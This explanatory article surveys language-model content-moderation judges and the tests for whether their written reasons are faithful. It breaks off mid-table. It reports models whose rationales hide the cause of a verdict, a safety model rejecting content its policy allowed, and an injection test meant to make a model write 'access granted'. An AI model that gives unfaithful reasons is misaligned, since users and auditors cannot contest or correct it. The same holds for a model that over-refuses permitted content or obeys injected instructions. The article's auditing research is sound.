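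OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026 it published teen-safety policies written as prompts for the model, and a copy of an OpenAI help page saved in June still described the model as a research preview. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper from November, uses both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard as baselines for a new model that receives no policy when it runs. The same month, OpenAI (2026) released a dedicated classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Other developers have continued to work on models that read a policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral that treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about a supplied policy.

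### The case for the judge

With a good judge, a platform could publish the exact text it applies, and a user could compare a post with it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) gives a working example. Anyone can read, criticise and adapt its prompts, which cover six subjects, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges.

The policy text also affects verdicts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models judge Bluesky posts using policies of varying detail. With only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. The researchers changed only the prompt. OpenAI uses the same flexibility internally, often launching a product under strict policies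 and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

A written reason also gives the user a claim to contest. The person who posted about karaoke could reply that nobody was killed and that H2 was never meant to cover slang.

I think this works for a single appeal even if the reason is unfaithful. Appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives without trying to find out what the judge was actually thinking, and a decision that nobody can justify under the rules should be overturned whatever caused it. The argument is weaker as a defence of the whole system, because a court is supposed to follow its earlier reasons in later cases and a model isn't bound by its earlier rationales. The same model could clear "My Methodist neighbours killed it at karaoke" because the phrase is slang, and each rationale would look reasonable on its own.

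The case also depends on the model citing the right rule, which is harder than getting the overall label right. Zhang and colleagues used language models to help write 3,000 policies for 1,000 chatbot conversations, and had people check a sample. They counted an answer as an exact match only if it listed every violated rule and no others.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts too |
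|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The test is severe, because a typical conversation violates around six rules, and stronger general models have since come out. But the karaoke platform needs exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched surface cues, for example by treating a statement that someone had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it. They also applied exceptions because of one suggestive phrase and missed context that ruled them out.

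A platform can reduce the problem by asking about one rule at a time, with the related rules already gathered. On policies with exceptions and conditions, this raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score from 2.0% to 42.3%, but required many more runs.

### Instructions that users cannot see

A published policy may be only part of what the model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt stacks", in which instructions from the company that made the model outrank those from the business using it, which outrank the end user's. A platform that writes a rule for such a model may not be able to see the rest of the stack. A hidden instruction from the provider to be cautious about religion could change the karaoke verdict while the rationale cited only H2.

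Their argument is based on how such systems work and includes no experiment on moderation verdicts. How strongly it applies depends on who runs the model. A platform that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard writes the top layer itself and can publish all of it. If another company hosts the model, the platform has to take the provider's word for what that layer contains. Even with an open model, software between the platform and the model can add text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that appends an instruction to the user's policy so that the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The addition is harmless and documented, but an auditor who tested the policy without it would be testing a slightly different judge.

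A platform may also keep its prompts or detailed rules secret. Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators would rather not disclose their prompts because they fear it would make evasion easier. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute those of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Rules at this level of detail improved the models' verdicts most. A platform could publish its broad principles but withhold the text that decides most borderline posts.

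The post can also contain instructions, and it ranks lowest in the hierarchy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put the system message first, but the model often failed to do so in OpenAI's tests. In one test, the system message prohibited writing "access granted", and the user message was meant to make the model write it anyway. The larger model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they were built on. These were chat tests, so the rates for moderation could differ.

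### The same policy in other words

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), all from Spotify, tested in *Policy-as-Prompt* whether the form of a policy matters when its meaning stays the same. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sort 2,115 texts into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. Moderators had already labelled the texts, which were mostly users' requests for playlists. The researchers then rewrote the policy with bullet points, with different punctuation, more briefly or at greater length.

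The prompt with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy one was the least. Two other versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% with changed punctuation and 79.0% with concise phrasing, yet they gave different verdicts on some of the same texts. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. The judge's written reasons wouldn't show that the prompt's wording had affected the verdict either. The judge might cite the hate rule under one prompt and say the text didn't break it under the other, but it would be unlikely to mention the punctuation.

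Newer models may be more consistent. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when the researchers varied how much of Bluesky's policy it received. Some of the changes were presumably improvements, since the fuller policy contained new information. But only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts broke the rules, so a change in a few verdicts per hundred could still be large compared with the number of violations.

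Long policies also pose a practical problem. OpenAI's early testing suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it can give reasonable results at around 10,000. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's, and a word is usually more than one token. A platform with rules like Meta's would have to shorten them or split them up. The judge would then apply a separate text written for it, which people reading the official rules would not see.

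Palla and colleagues also point out that platforms lose some protection against mistakes when they stop using labels. Some of the reviewers' mistakes cancel out in a large labelled dataset, but a badly phrased sentence in a prompt can affect every post the rule covers. They also worry that platforms will start to prefer rules that models handle well over rules that suit their communities.

### What training fills in

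No policy defines every word. If H2 forbids "celebrating" violence, the judge has to decide whether a joke counts, and it does so using associations it learned in training. The effect of these associations is clearest when two models apply the same policy to the same posts. When Majumdar and colleagues compared Shieldstral with a general Mistral model using Bluesky's full policy, Shieldstral flagged 34% of random posts and the Mistral model flagged 10%.

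Safety training can also make a model less likely to follow the rules it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image-moderation models often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a safety model called QwenGuard rejected content even when the supplied policy allowed it. The last column of the table above may reflect the same problem in text. Zhang and colleagues invented the concepts in that column to stop models relying on what they already knew, and scores fell sharply.

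The reasons that models cite partly show these differences. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, to justify their labels with excerpts from the policy. When the models agreed on a label, they cited rules with similar frequency (rank correlation 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. One post combined an obscene insult to Christ with the same insult to the reader. Gemma labelled it intolerance and cited the attack on Christian feelings, while Qwen labelled it rude because of the language.

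The citations show something about how each model interpreted the policy, but not which model was right or whether the cited rule produced the label. Two of the researchers judged which model made the better decision and which gave the better support, and their agreement was poor, at 0.27 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited, and 40% were cited by neither model. The uncited rules may not have applied to the posts, or the models may have relied on a few familiar rules.

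Palla and colleagues point out that when a judge gets a post wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or the combination. They propose keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to the prompt and the reason for it, together with logs of inputs and verdicts. With such a record, the karaoke platform could find out whether the post would have stayed up under last month's wording, but not why this model associates "Muslim" with risk. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models, which cannot take responsibility for a decision, should only assist the people who make it.

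## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

An attribution for a classifier's score and a language-model judge's written reason are both claims about what produced a verdict. Nobody has a correct account of the model's workings to compare them with, so researchers check them indirectly, mostly by changing the post, the prompt or the reasoning trace and running the model again.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

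Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say a faithful explanation must accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, while a plausible one need only convince people. The overlap scores in HateXplain and X-MuTeST therefore measure only plausibility. If three moderators agree that "killed" is the reason to flag the karaoke post, they have given their own reason, and the model's verdict may have had another cause. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Correct labels don't establish faithfulness either, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken verdict has to describe bad reasoning.

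An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights would look sensible only when the model was right, but they would not reflect how the model works.

Any explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful. They propose asking instead how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input. For example, a judge's reasons might be faithful for spam but not for posts about religion.

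### False causes and missing causes

Suppose a judge flags the karaoke post and gives "violent language" as its reason. If it would have flagged the post with any other verb in place of "killed", the reason is false. If "killed" did contribute but the judge would have cleared the same sentence about Christians, the reason is true but incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A few sentences cannot include everything in a computation with billions of weights, so a missing cause does not prove that the stated causes are false. This is a fair point about what a test can show, but how much an omission matters depends on what is missing. An explanation of the decision on the karaoke post could leave out a small effect of the word "neighbours" without harming anyone,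 but leaving out the religion would hide possible discrimination.

According to *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), a useful explanation must mention the features that influenced the prediction and leave out those that did not. An explanation that listed every word in a post would include every word that mattered, but the reader could not tell which ones those were.

### Deleting the words that an explanation names

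If an explanation names the words that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for testing explanations, turn these two expectations into formulas:

comprehensiveness = f(post) − f(post without the named words)

sufficiency gap = f(post) − f(named words alone)

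Here f is the model's score for its original verdict. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap.

Suppose the platform has retrained its classifier once more. The karaoke post still scores 0.81, and the attributions still rank "Muslim" and "killed" highest.

| Text given to the classifier | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke | 0.81 | |
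| My neighbours it at karaoke | 0.12 | Comprehensiveness 0.69 |
| Muslim killed | 0.74 | Sufficiency gap 0.07 |

The explanation does well on both measures. Before trusting the result, an auditor should also delete two random words for comparison, as DeYoung and colleagues do, because some classifiers lose confidence whichever words are deleted. A negative comprehensiveness would mean the classifier became more confident without the words given as its reasons.

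The auditor also has to decide how many words to count as named. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that people highlight or repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. In a seven-word post, the three smallest shares are each less than one word, so a fixed number makes more sense.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for judges that return only a label, with no score to subtract. Comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the words named in the explanation changes the label, and 0 if it does not. Sufficiency is 1 if those words alone are enough to keep the label, and 0 otherwise. The auditor averages each measure over many posts.

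Written reasons are also hard to test because someone has to decide which words in the post a phrase like "violent language" refers to. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by building a new input from the explanation and checking whether the model makes the same prediction. This method requires tasks whose explanations can stand in for the input, so it would adapt badly to moderation. For example, the explanation "The post celebrates the killing of members of a religious group" describes a violation, but it would not break any rules if someone posted it.

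Deletion tests assume that some words matter more than others and that each word contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. This assumption fails when words are redundant, as does occlusion. The bigger weakness is that deletion produces strange text, a problem SHAP and LIME share. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that a score may then drop either because information was removed or because the model was not trained on text like this. Deletion can also create a new meaning. "Muslim killed" reads like a headline about a death, and its score of 0.74 may reflect that.

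### Swapping one feature

A swap test replaces one feature of a post with an alternative and leaves the rest unchanged, so the result is usually an ordinary sentence. The auditor then compares the verdicts on the two versions and reads the explanations.

A language-model judge flags the post "My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke" for "violent language". To test that explanation, an auditor changes "Muslim" to "Christian" and resubmits the post, and the judge clears it. Both versions contain the same verb and the policy protects both groups, so violent language cannot account for the difference, and the explanation has left out a cause.

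The auditor needs to make another swap, of the verb, to find out whether the stated reason is false as well as incomplete. If the judge clears "My Muslim neighbours sang well at karaoke", then "killed it" did contribute and the reason was only incomplete. If the judge flags that post too, the reason was false.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, extend the method to every concept in a text. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the neighbours' religion or the kind of event, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the text with one value changed at a time. The model under test then answers each version several times, which gives two numbers for every concept. One is its actual effect on the verdict:

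CE = average over alternatives of D( verdicts on the edited post ‖ verdicts on the original )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. If the judge flags the Muslim version nine times in ten and the Christian version once in ten, the effect of religion is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.76

The other number is the effect that the explanations imply, measured as the share of them that present the concept as a cause. For religion it is zero here, because every explanation cites violence instead. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts. The score falls when explanations omit strong causes or cite things that made no difference.

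Atanasova and colleagues insert words instead of replacing them. They train a model to find an insertion that flips the prediction, and count the explanation of the new prediction as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words. They acknowledge that an insertion could flip the prediction by shifting the tested model's focus to another part of the text. If adding "finally" to the karaoke post led the judge to interpret "killed" literally, an explanation that cited only "killed" might be partly right.

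Swapping words can also change more than the auditor intended. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a toxicity classifier should treat them differently. Such pairs would make a fairness test misleading. They are less of a problem for a faithfulness test, because the explanation should still mention whatever changed the decision, but the auditor must accept either "uses a slur" or "mentions sexuality" as an answer.

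Small edits to a post can also flip a verdict for no good reason, as rewording the policy did in Spotify's tests. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and of identical inputs producing different outputs on different runs. A test that swaps one religion for another therefore needs a control edit that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as changing "neighbours" to "neighbors".

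### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the auditor adds something irrelevant that pushes the model towards a particular answer, and checks whether the explanation admits its influence. For a judge that normally clears a post, the cue could be a line saying that a senior moderator has already marked it as a violation. Only cases where the verdict moves to the one the cue suggests count:

articulation rate = verdicts moved by the cue whose explanation names it as a reason ÷ all verdicts moved by the cue

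*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) sorts reasoning traces by whether they rely on the cue, mention it but discard it, or never mention it, and counts only the first group as faithful. If a trace dismisses the moderator's note but the decision follows it anyway, the trace is arguably worse than one that never mentions the note, because it contains a false statement about what caused the decision.

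Some researchers use pairs of questions in which a cue points to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. They analyse the traces where the model's answer follows the cue both times, and also record whether a trace argues for one answer and then abruptly gives the other. In moderation, a trace that explains at length why "killed it" is slang and then ends in "violation" would be a warning sign even if it never mentioned the cue, such as a moderator's note.

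A cue test is useful because the auditor planted the cue and so knows one real cause. But Zaman and Srivastava point out that it measures only whether an explanation reports a known intervention. A trace could omit the note and still describe the other causes accurately. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that a model may not recognise a subtle cue as a feature of the text, in which case its failure to mention the cue reveals little.

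To separate incomplete explanations from false ones, Zaman and Srivastava generate many traces for the same input. If n of them follow the cue and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They interpret a steep rise with k as a sign that the model can report the cue but often leaves it out. This may be right about the model, but a user whose post is flagged gets one explanation. A cause that turns up in one trace out of sixteen is usually missing from that user's notice.

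Cue tests also give developers an incentive to train models to mention planted hints. This training would raise articulation rates, but it might not make the models any better at reporting that a group's name had influenced them.

### Changing the reasoning trace

The tests so far change what goes into the model. If a judge reasons before giving its verdict, one can also change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes with it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) change the reasoning in four ways, each meant to check for one possible failure.

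| Change to the trace | Possibility it checks |
|---|---|
| Cut it short | Later steps came after the answer was settled |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written |
| Replace it with dots | Extra computation helps, whatever the text says |
| Reword it | The exact phrasing carries hidden information |

*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for cutting the trace short before step i:

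sᵢ = log p(verdict | post, whole trace) − log p(verdict | post, steps before i)

Suppose the judge's trace on the karaoke post states first that the neighbours are Muslim, then that "killed" describes violence, and finally that the tone is approving. With the whole trace, the probability of "violation" is 0.90. If the probability is 0.88 after the first step, the formula gives 0.02, which means the later steps about violence and tone had almost no effect. If it is only 0.30 after the first step, the formula gives 1.10, which means the later steps had a large effect.

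Zaman and Srivastava also use a variant that changes the model instead of the text. They train the model further to make it unlearn one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes when it responds without a reasoning trace.

Edited reasoning steps can look as odd as edited posts. A model may ignore or correct a hand-written sentence that does not fit, which makes the trace seem less influential than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) recommends having the model generate the alternative steps itself, so that they fit the surrounding text. Cutting the trace short partly avoids the problem because it inserts nothing.

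The result is also easy to overinterpret. Lanham and colleagues accept that a trace written after the model had in effect settled on its answer could still be accurate, just as a person can correctly explain a snap decision afterwards. A trace that affects the verdict can also omit something important.

Balasubramanian and colleagues raise the deeper objection that something hidden could drive both the trace and the verdict. The word "Muslim" might make the model more likely to write about violence and, separately, more likely to answer "violation". The trace and the verdict would then change together even if neither affected the other.

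Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes with *causal mediation analysis*. They apply it to planted cues, but it works for swaps as well. Take a judge that writes one trace for the Muslim version of the post and another for the Christian version, with neither trace naming the religion. The auditor mixes them, where p is the probability of "violation":

direct effect = p(Muslim post, Christian trace) − p(Christian post, Christian trace)

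indirect effect = p(Christian post, Muslim trace) − p(Christian post, Christian trace)

If the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.10, the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.60. Most of religion's influence then passes through a trace that never mentions it. The trace contributed to the model's verdict, but someone reading it would not learn that religion was involved.

### Asking for the edit that would flip the verdict

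A judge can also explain a verdict by rewriting the post so that the verdict would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) check whether such an edit is valid, meaning that the model does give the other answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would have worked. They submit the edited version in a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may be influenced by it.

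Validity alone is too easy. A judge that replaced the whole karaoke post with "Nice weather today" would flip the verdict and explain nothing. The researchers therefore also measure

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest edit that flips the verdict)

where d is a measure of difference. Suppose the judge proposes "My friends sang well at karaoke", which drops or replaces four words. If changing "Muslim" to "Christian" is enough, the nearest edit takes one word and the excess is three. The judge's edit is valid, but it hides which of the four changes mattered.

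Finding the nearest edit is the hard part. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues use tables with a few features, such as age and education, so they can run the model on every possible combination, which nobody can do with sentences. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how much of the original text an edit preserves, and states explicitly that this does not rule out a smaller edit.

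### Predicting the next verdict

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do with similar posts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build a test on this. A reader sees a case and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a related case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

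normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 60% of verdicts correctly without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. The measure is unstable when the verdicts are easy to guess. If readers already predict 98 of 100 verdicts correctly without the explanation, one more correct prediction produces a gain of 0.5.

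A reader told that the karaoke post was flagged for "violent language" would expect the judge to flag the Christian version too, but it doesn't. The same reason might help predict the judge's decisions on posts about other topics that use "murdered" or "destroyed". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures whether an explanation allows predictions about other inputs and whether those predictions are correct. "Violent language" allows predictions about many posts, but they may often be wrong.

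The choice of new posts largely determines what the test measures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues criticise earlier work for changing only one thing at a time, for using incoherent edits and for straying so far from the original case that prediction depends on outside knowledge. They instead use related cases from real data that differ in at most two features. A moderation auditor could likewise choose real posts with similar wording.

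The reader can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. A language model is cheaper, but its predictions may not show what a user would understand. Something other than the stated reason might also improve either reader's predictions. For example, a hesitant tone could reveal that a post was borderline even if the stated reason was false.

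### Why the tests disagree, and why passing is not proof

The explanation "violent language" can pass one test and fail another on the same post. It passes a deletion test if removing "killed" changes the verdict. It fails a swap test if changing the religious group named in the post also changes the verdict, because the explanation omits religion. In a reader-prediction test, where people use the explanation to predict verdicts on new posts, it could help if those posts vary the verb but mislead if they vary the group. These tests measure different properties, so an average of their results would mean little.

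Passing every test would still not prove that an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that this is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could reach its verdict by one internal process and write its reason by another, and the two could agree on every post the auditor tried. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that one good counterexample can show that a method is not always faithful, while proving that it is would require checking an enormous range of inputs.

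Parcalabescu and Frank try to get closer to the model's internal workings by computing SHAP values twice, once for the answer and once for the words of the explanation, and comparing them. If "Muslim" contributed most to the answer and "killed" contributed most to the explanation, the model probably produced the two in different ways. They still classify this as a measure of self-consistency.

Researchers can also check how well faithfulness tests work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. It uses edited models, which give researchers good grounds for knowing what caused an answer. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, while one that cites her album sales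 is not. A test that cannot distinguish the two deserves little weight elsewhere, though success with simple facts does not guarantee success with hate speech.

### Comparing a classifier with a judge

Deletion, swap, cue and reader-prediction tests work for both kinds of system. The other two need a model that writes.

| Test | Classifier with attributions | Judge with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
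| Deletion | Yes | Yes, once someone links the reason to words |
| Swap | Yes | Yes |
| Cue | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the trace | No, it has no trace | Yes, if the auditor can supply an edited trace |
| Asking for a minimal edit | No, though software can search for one | Yes |
| Reader prediction | Yes | Yes |

Swap and cue tests are probably the best basis for comparing the two kinds of system, because the auditor can submit the same natural-looking posts to both and needs only their verdicts and explanations. Deletion tests favor attributions from methods such as occlusion, which also find important words by deleting them.

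Even with swaps, the two kinds of explanation differ in form. Attributions assign a number to every word, so in a sense they always mention "Muslim", whereas a judge's reason mentions only a few things. The auditor should therefore set a cut-off in advance, such as counting only the two highest-ranked words as named. The auditor can also include features that make no difference, such as the karaoke venue, and mark down explanations that cite them.

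The format of an explanation could also distort a test of how well readers predict a model's decisions, since people may find a sentence easier to use than a column of numbers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reduces this difference by putting attributions into words before comparing them with a model's own rationales. Readers might see "The words 'Muslim' and 'killed' raised the score most" for the classifier and "The post contains violent language" for the judge.

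## Do written reasons name what moved the verdict?

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used swap tests on hate speech to compare two ways of finding biased verdicts: computing attributions and asking a language model.

### Asking a model whether race influenced it

The researchers took online comments that mention a group by race, gender or religion, and left out those with slurs, since a slur can be a proper reason for a flag. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, as classifiers. They also prompted three small general language models, one from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, to answer whether each comment was toxic. To measure how unfair a single prediction was, they replaced the group's name with each alternative in turn:

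unfairness = | f(post) − average of f(post with another group named) |

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the label it gave the original post. Suppose a model calls the karaoke post toxic with a probability of 0.90, but the probability of that label is 0.30 for the Christian version and 0.50 for a Jewish one. The alternatives average 0.40, so the unfairness is 0.50, or 50 points on the 100-point scale used in the results below.

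Wang and colleagues then applied 16 attribution variants and checked whether the group's name had a large attribution where unfairness was high. For race, the best variant's correlation with unfairness was 0.66 on BERT, the fine-tuned classifier, but only 0.32 on Qwen3-4B, the prompted language model. Attributions therefore exposed bias better in the classifier than in the language model.

As an alternative, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B, after it had labelled 4,000 comments about race, whether stereotypes or biases related to race had influenced each answer. It said yes for 86 predictions, which were less biased on average than the rest. The researchers also asked it to pick the five words that most influenced each decision, and counted a prediction as biased if a race word was among them. They then put both questions about Qwen's predictions to OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

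The last row of the table is a simple gradient measure. It flags the half of the predictions where the gradient at the race word is longest, regardless of whether the word raises or lowers the score.

| Method | Predictions flagged as biased | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
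| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient length, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the number of predictions each method flagged by their average unfairness, then dividing by the total unfairness, gives the share that the method caught. The gradient measure caught about 98%. GPT-OSS-120B's yes-or-no answers caught about 17% while flagging a tenth of the predictions, which is better than chance. Qwen3-4B's own answers caught less than a tenth of one percent. Its five-word lists caught about 72% but flagged half of the predictions.

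The comparison was not quite even. The gradient measure needs the model's weights, and the researchers specified which words refer to race. Qwen3-4B's answer depended on its interpretation of "stereotype or bias", so it could have answered no when the word "Black" affected the label in a way it classed as justified. The rationales a moderator would read are also not yes-or-no answers or lists of five words. Still, if the model answers a direct question about race so poorly, an ordinary rationale is unlikely to be more accurate.

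Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompting because, with these, the attributions pointed mostly to the reasoning steps rather than the comment. Their results therefore don't cover a judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard as people normally run it.

Attributions also failed as a way to choose the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred sample comments ranked the prompted models perfectly, and no attribution method consistently did nearly as well. An auditor who can run swaps should count how often the verdict changes, and use attributions only to find suspicious cases within one model.

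An attribution method's score on a faithfulness test was also a poor guide to how well it found bias. On BERT, the method DecompX did best on comprehensiveness, the drop in score after deleting the words ranked highest, but its correlation with unfairness was 0.40. Occlusion with the plus and minus signs removed was second worst on comprehensiveness and had the highest correlation, 0.66. The deletion test covers every word in the comment, while the unfairness score depends only on what happens when one group's name replaces another.

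### The same insult, aimed at different groups

A more recent moderation experiment does use free-text reasons from current models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) queried DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a public suite of test sentences from 2021, and filled each in turn with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each model returned a label, a confidence score and a rationale. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%.

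For each group, Wang and Song calculated how many more hateful statements a model missed than it missed for the other groups on identical templates:

excess misses = average over templates of ( miss for this group − share of the other six groups missed )

A miss counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches it for all six other groups, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM.

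The rationales differed along with the labels. Hy4 cleared "I really can't stand women like you", describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but flagged the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its rationale for the miss described the hostility as personal or as not targeting a group, while its rationale for at least one other version cited protected status. DeepSeek's rationales differed in the same way in 9 of 16 such templates.

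"Women like you" and "trans people like you" have the same grammar, so grammar cannot explain why one counts as personal and the other doesn't. The rationale leaves out that the group's name made the difference, but it may still describe a real step towards the verdict. If Hy4 tends to treat hostility to women as a private quarrel, then "personal dislike" accurately describes how it classified the sentence, but doesn't explain why it did so only for women. A moderator who saw only one verdict would have no reason to suspect anything, but an auditor with both versions would learn which distinction the model was drawing, which a score alone could not show.

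Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. In most of the remaining misses, the models still framed the attack as personal. For example, DeepSeek described a threat to murder "that woman" as violent intent towards an individual, though it called the same threat hate speech when it targeted any of the six other groups.

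Statements about immigrants were an exception. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and once it was added to the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 of these statements that it had caught before. The definition was the only thing the researchers had changed, and Hy4's rationales correctly gave the absence of immigrants from its list as the reason. MiniMax's rationales also showed the source of a different error. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and its rationales noted the quotation but still treated the quoted words as grounds for flagging the post.

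A model may name a cause more readily when the cause sounds like a rule. It might cite "not on the list" but omit "the target was a woman" because only the first is an acceptable reason for a verdict. The evidence for this is thin, because Wang and Song searched the rationales for set phrases and did not calculate an articulation rate for every verdict that changed.

Wang and Song's experiment has other limits. HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese companies. Each model also judged each sentence only once. Wang and Song set the models' randomness setting to zero, which reduces but does not remove the run-to-run variation that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about.

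The karaoke post illustrates the opposite error, in which the judge flags a harmless mention of a group. Wang and Song found little of this. Some models seemed to over-flag posts about Black people and gay people, but most of the gap disappeared once they compared identical templates. The gap came largely from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers already had the weakness on women in 2021, when their error rate for women was roughly twice that for other groups. Language-model judges still have this weakness, though they also give written reasons for their verdicts.

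### Quoted words that make no difference

Many rationales quote part of the post. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) tests whether the quoted words affected the verdict by masking them and running the model again. For a post the model labelled hateful, the score is the size of the change in its probability of "hateful". If a judge quotes "killed it" from the karaoke post and masking those words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the quotation scores 0.05. For a post labelled harmless, the score is 1 minus the size of the change, because removing a few words from a harmless post should make little difference.

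They tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on six hate speech datasets. The table shows results for six of the models on two datasets discussed earlier, HateXplain and HateCheck.

| Model | Quotation score, HateXplain | Quotation score, HateCheck | Accuracy, HateCheck |
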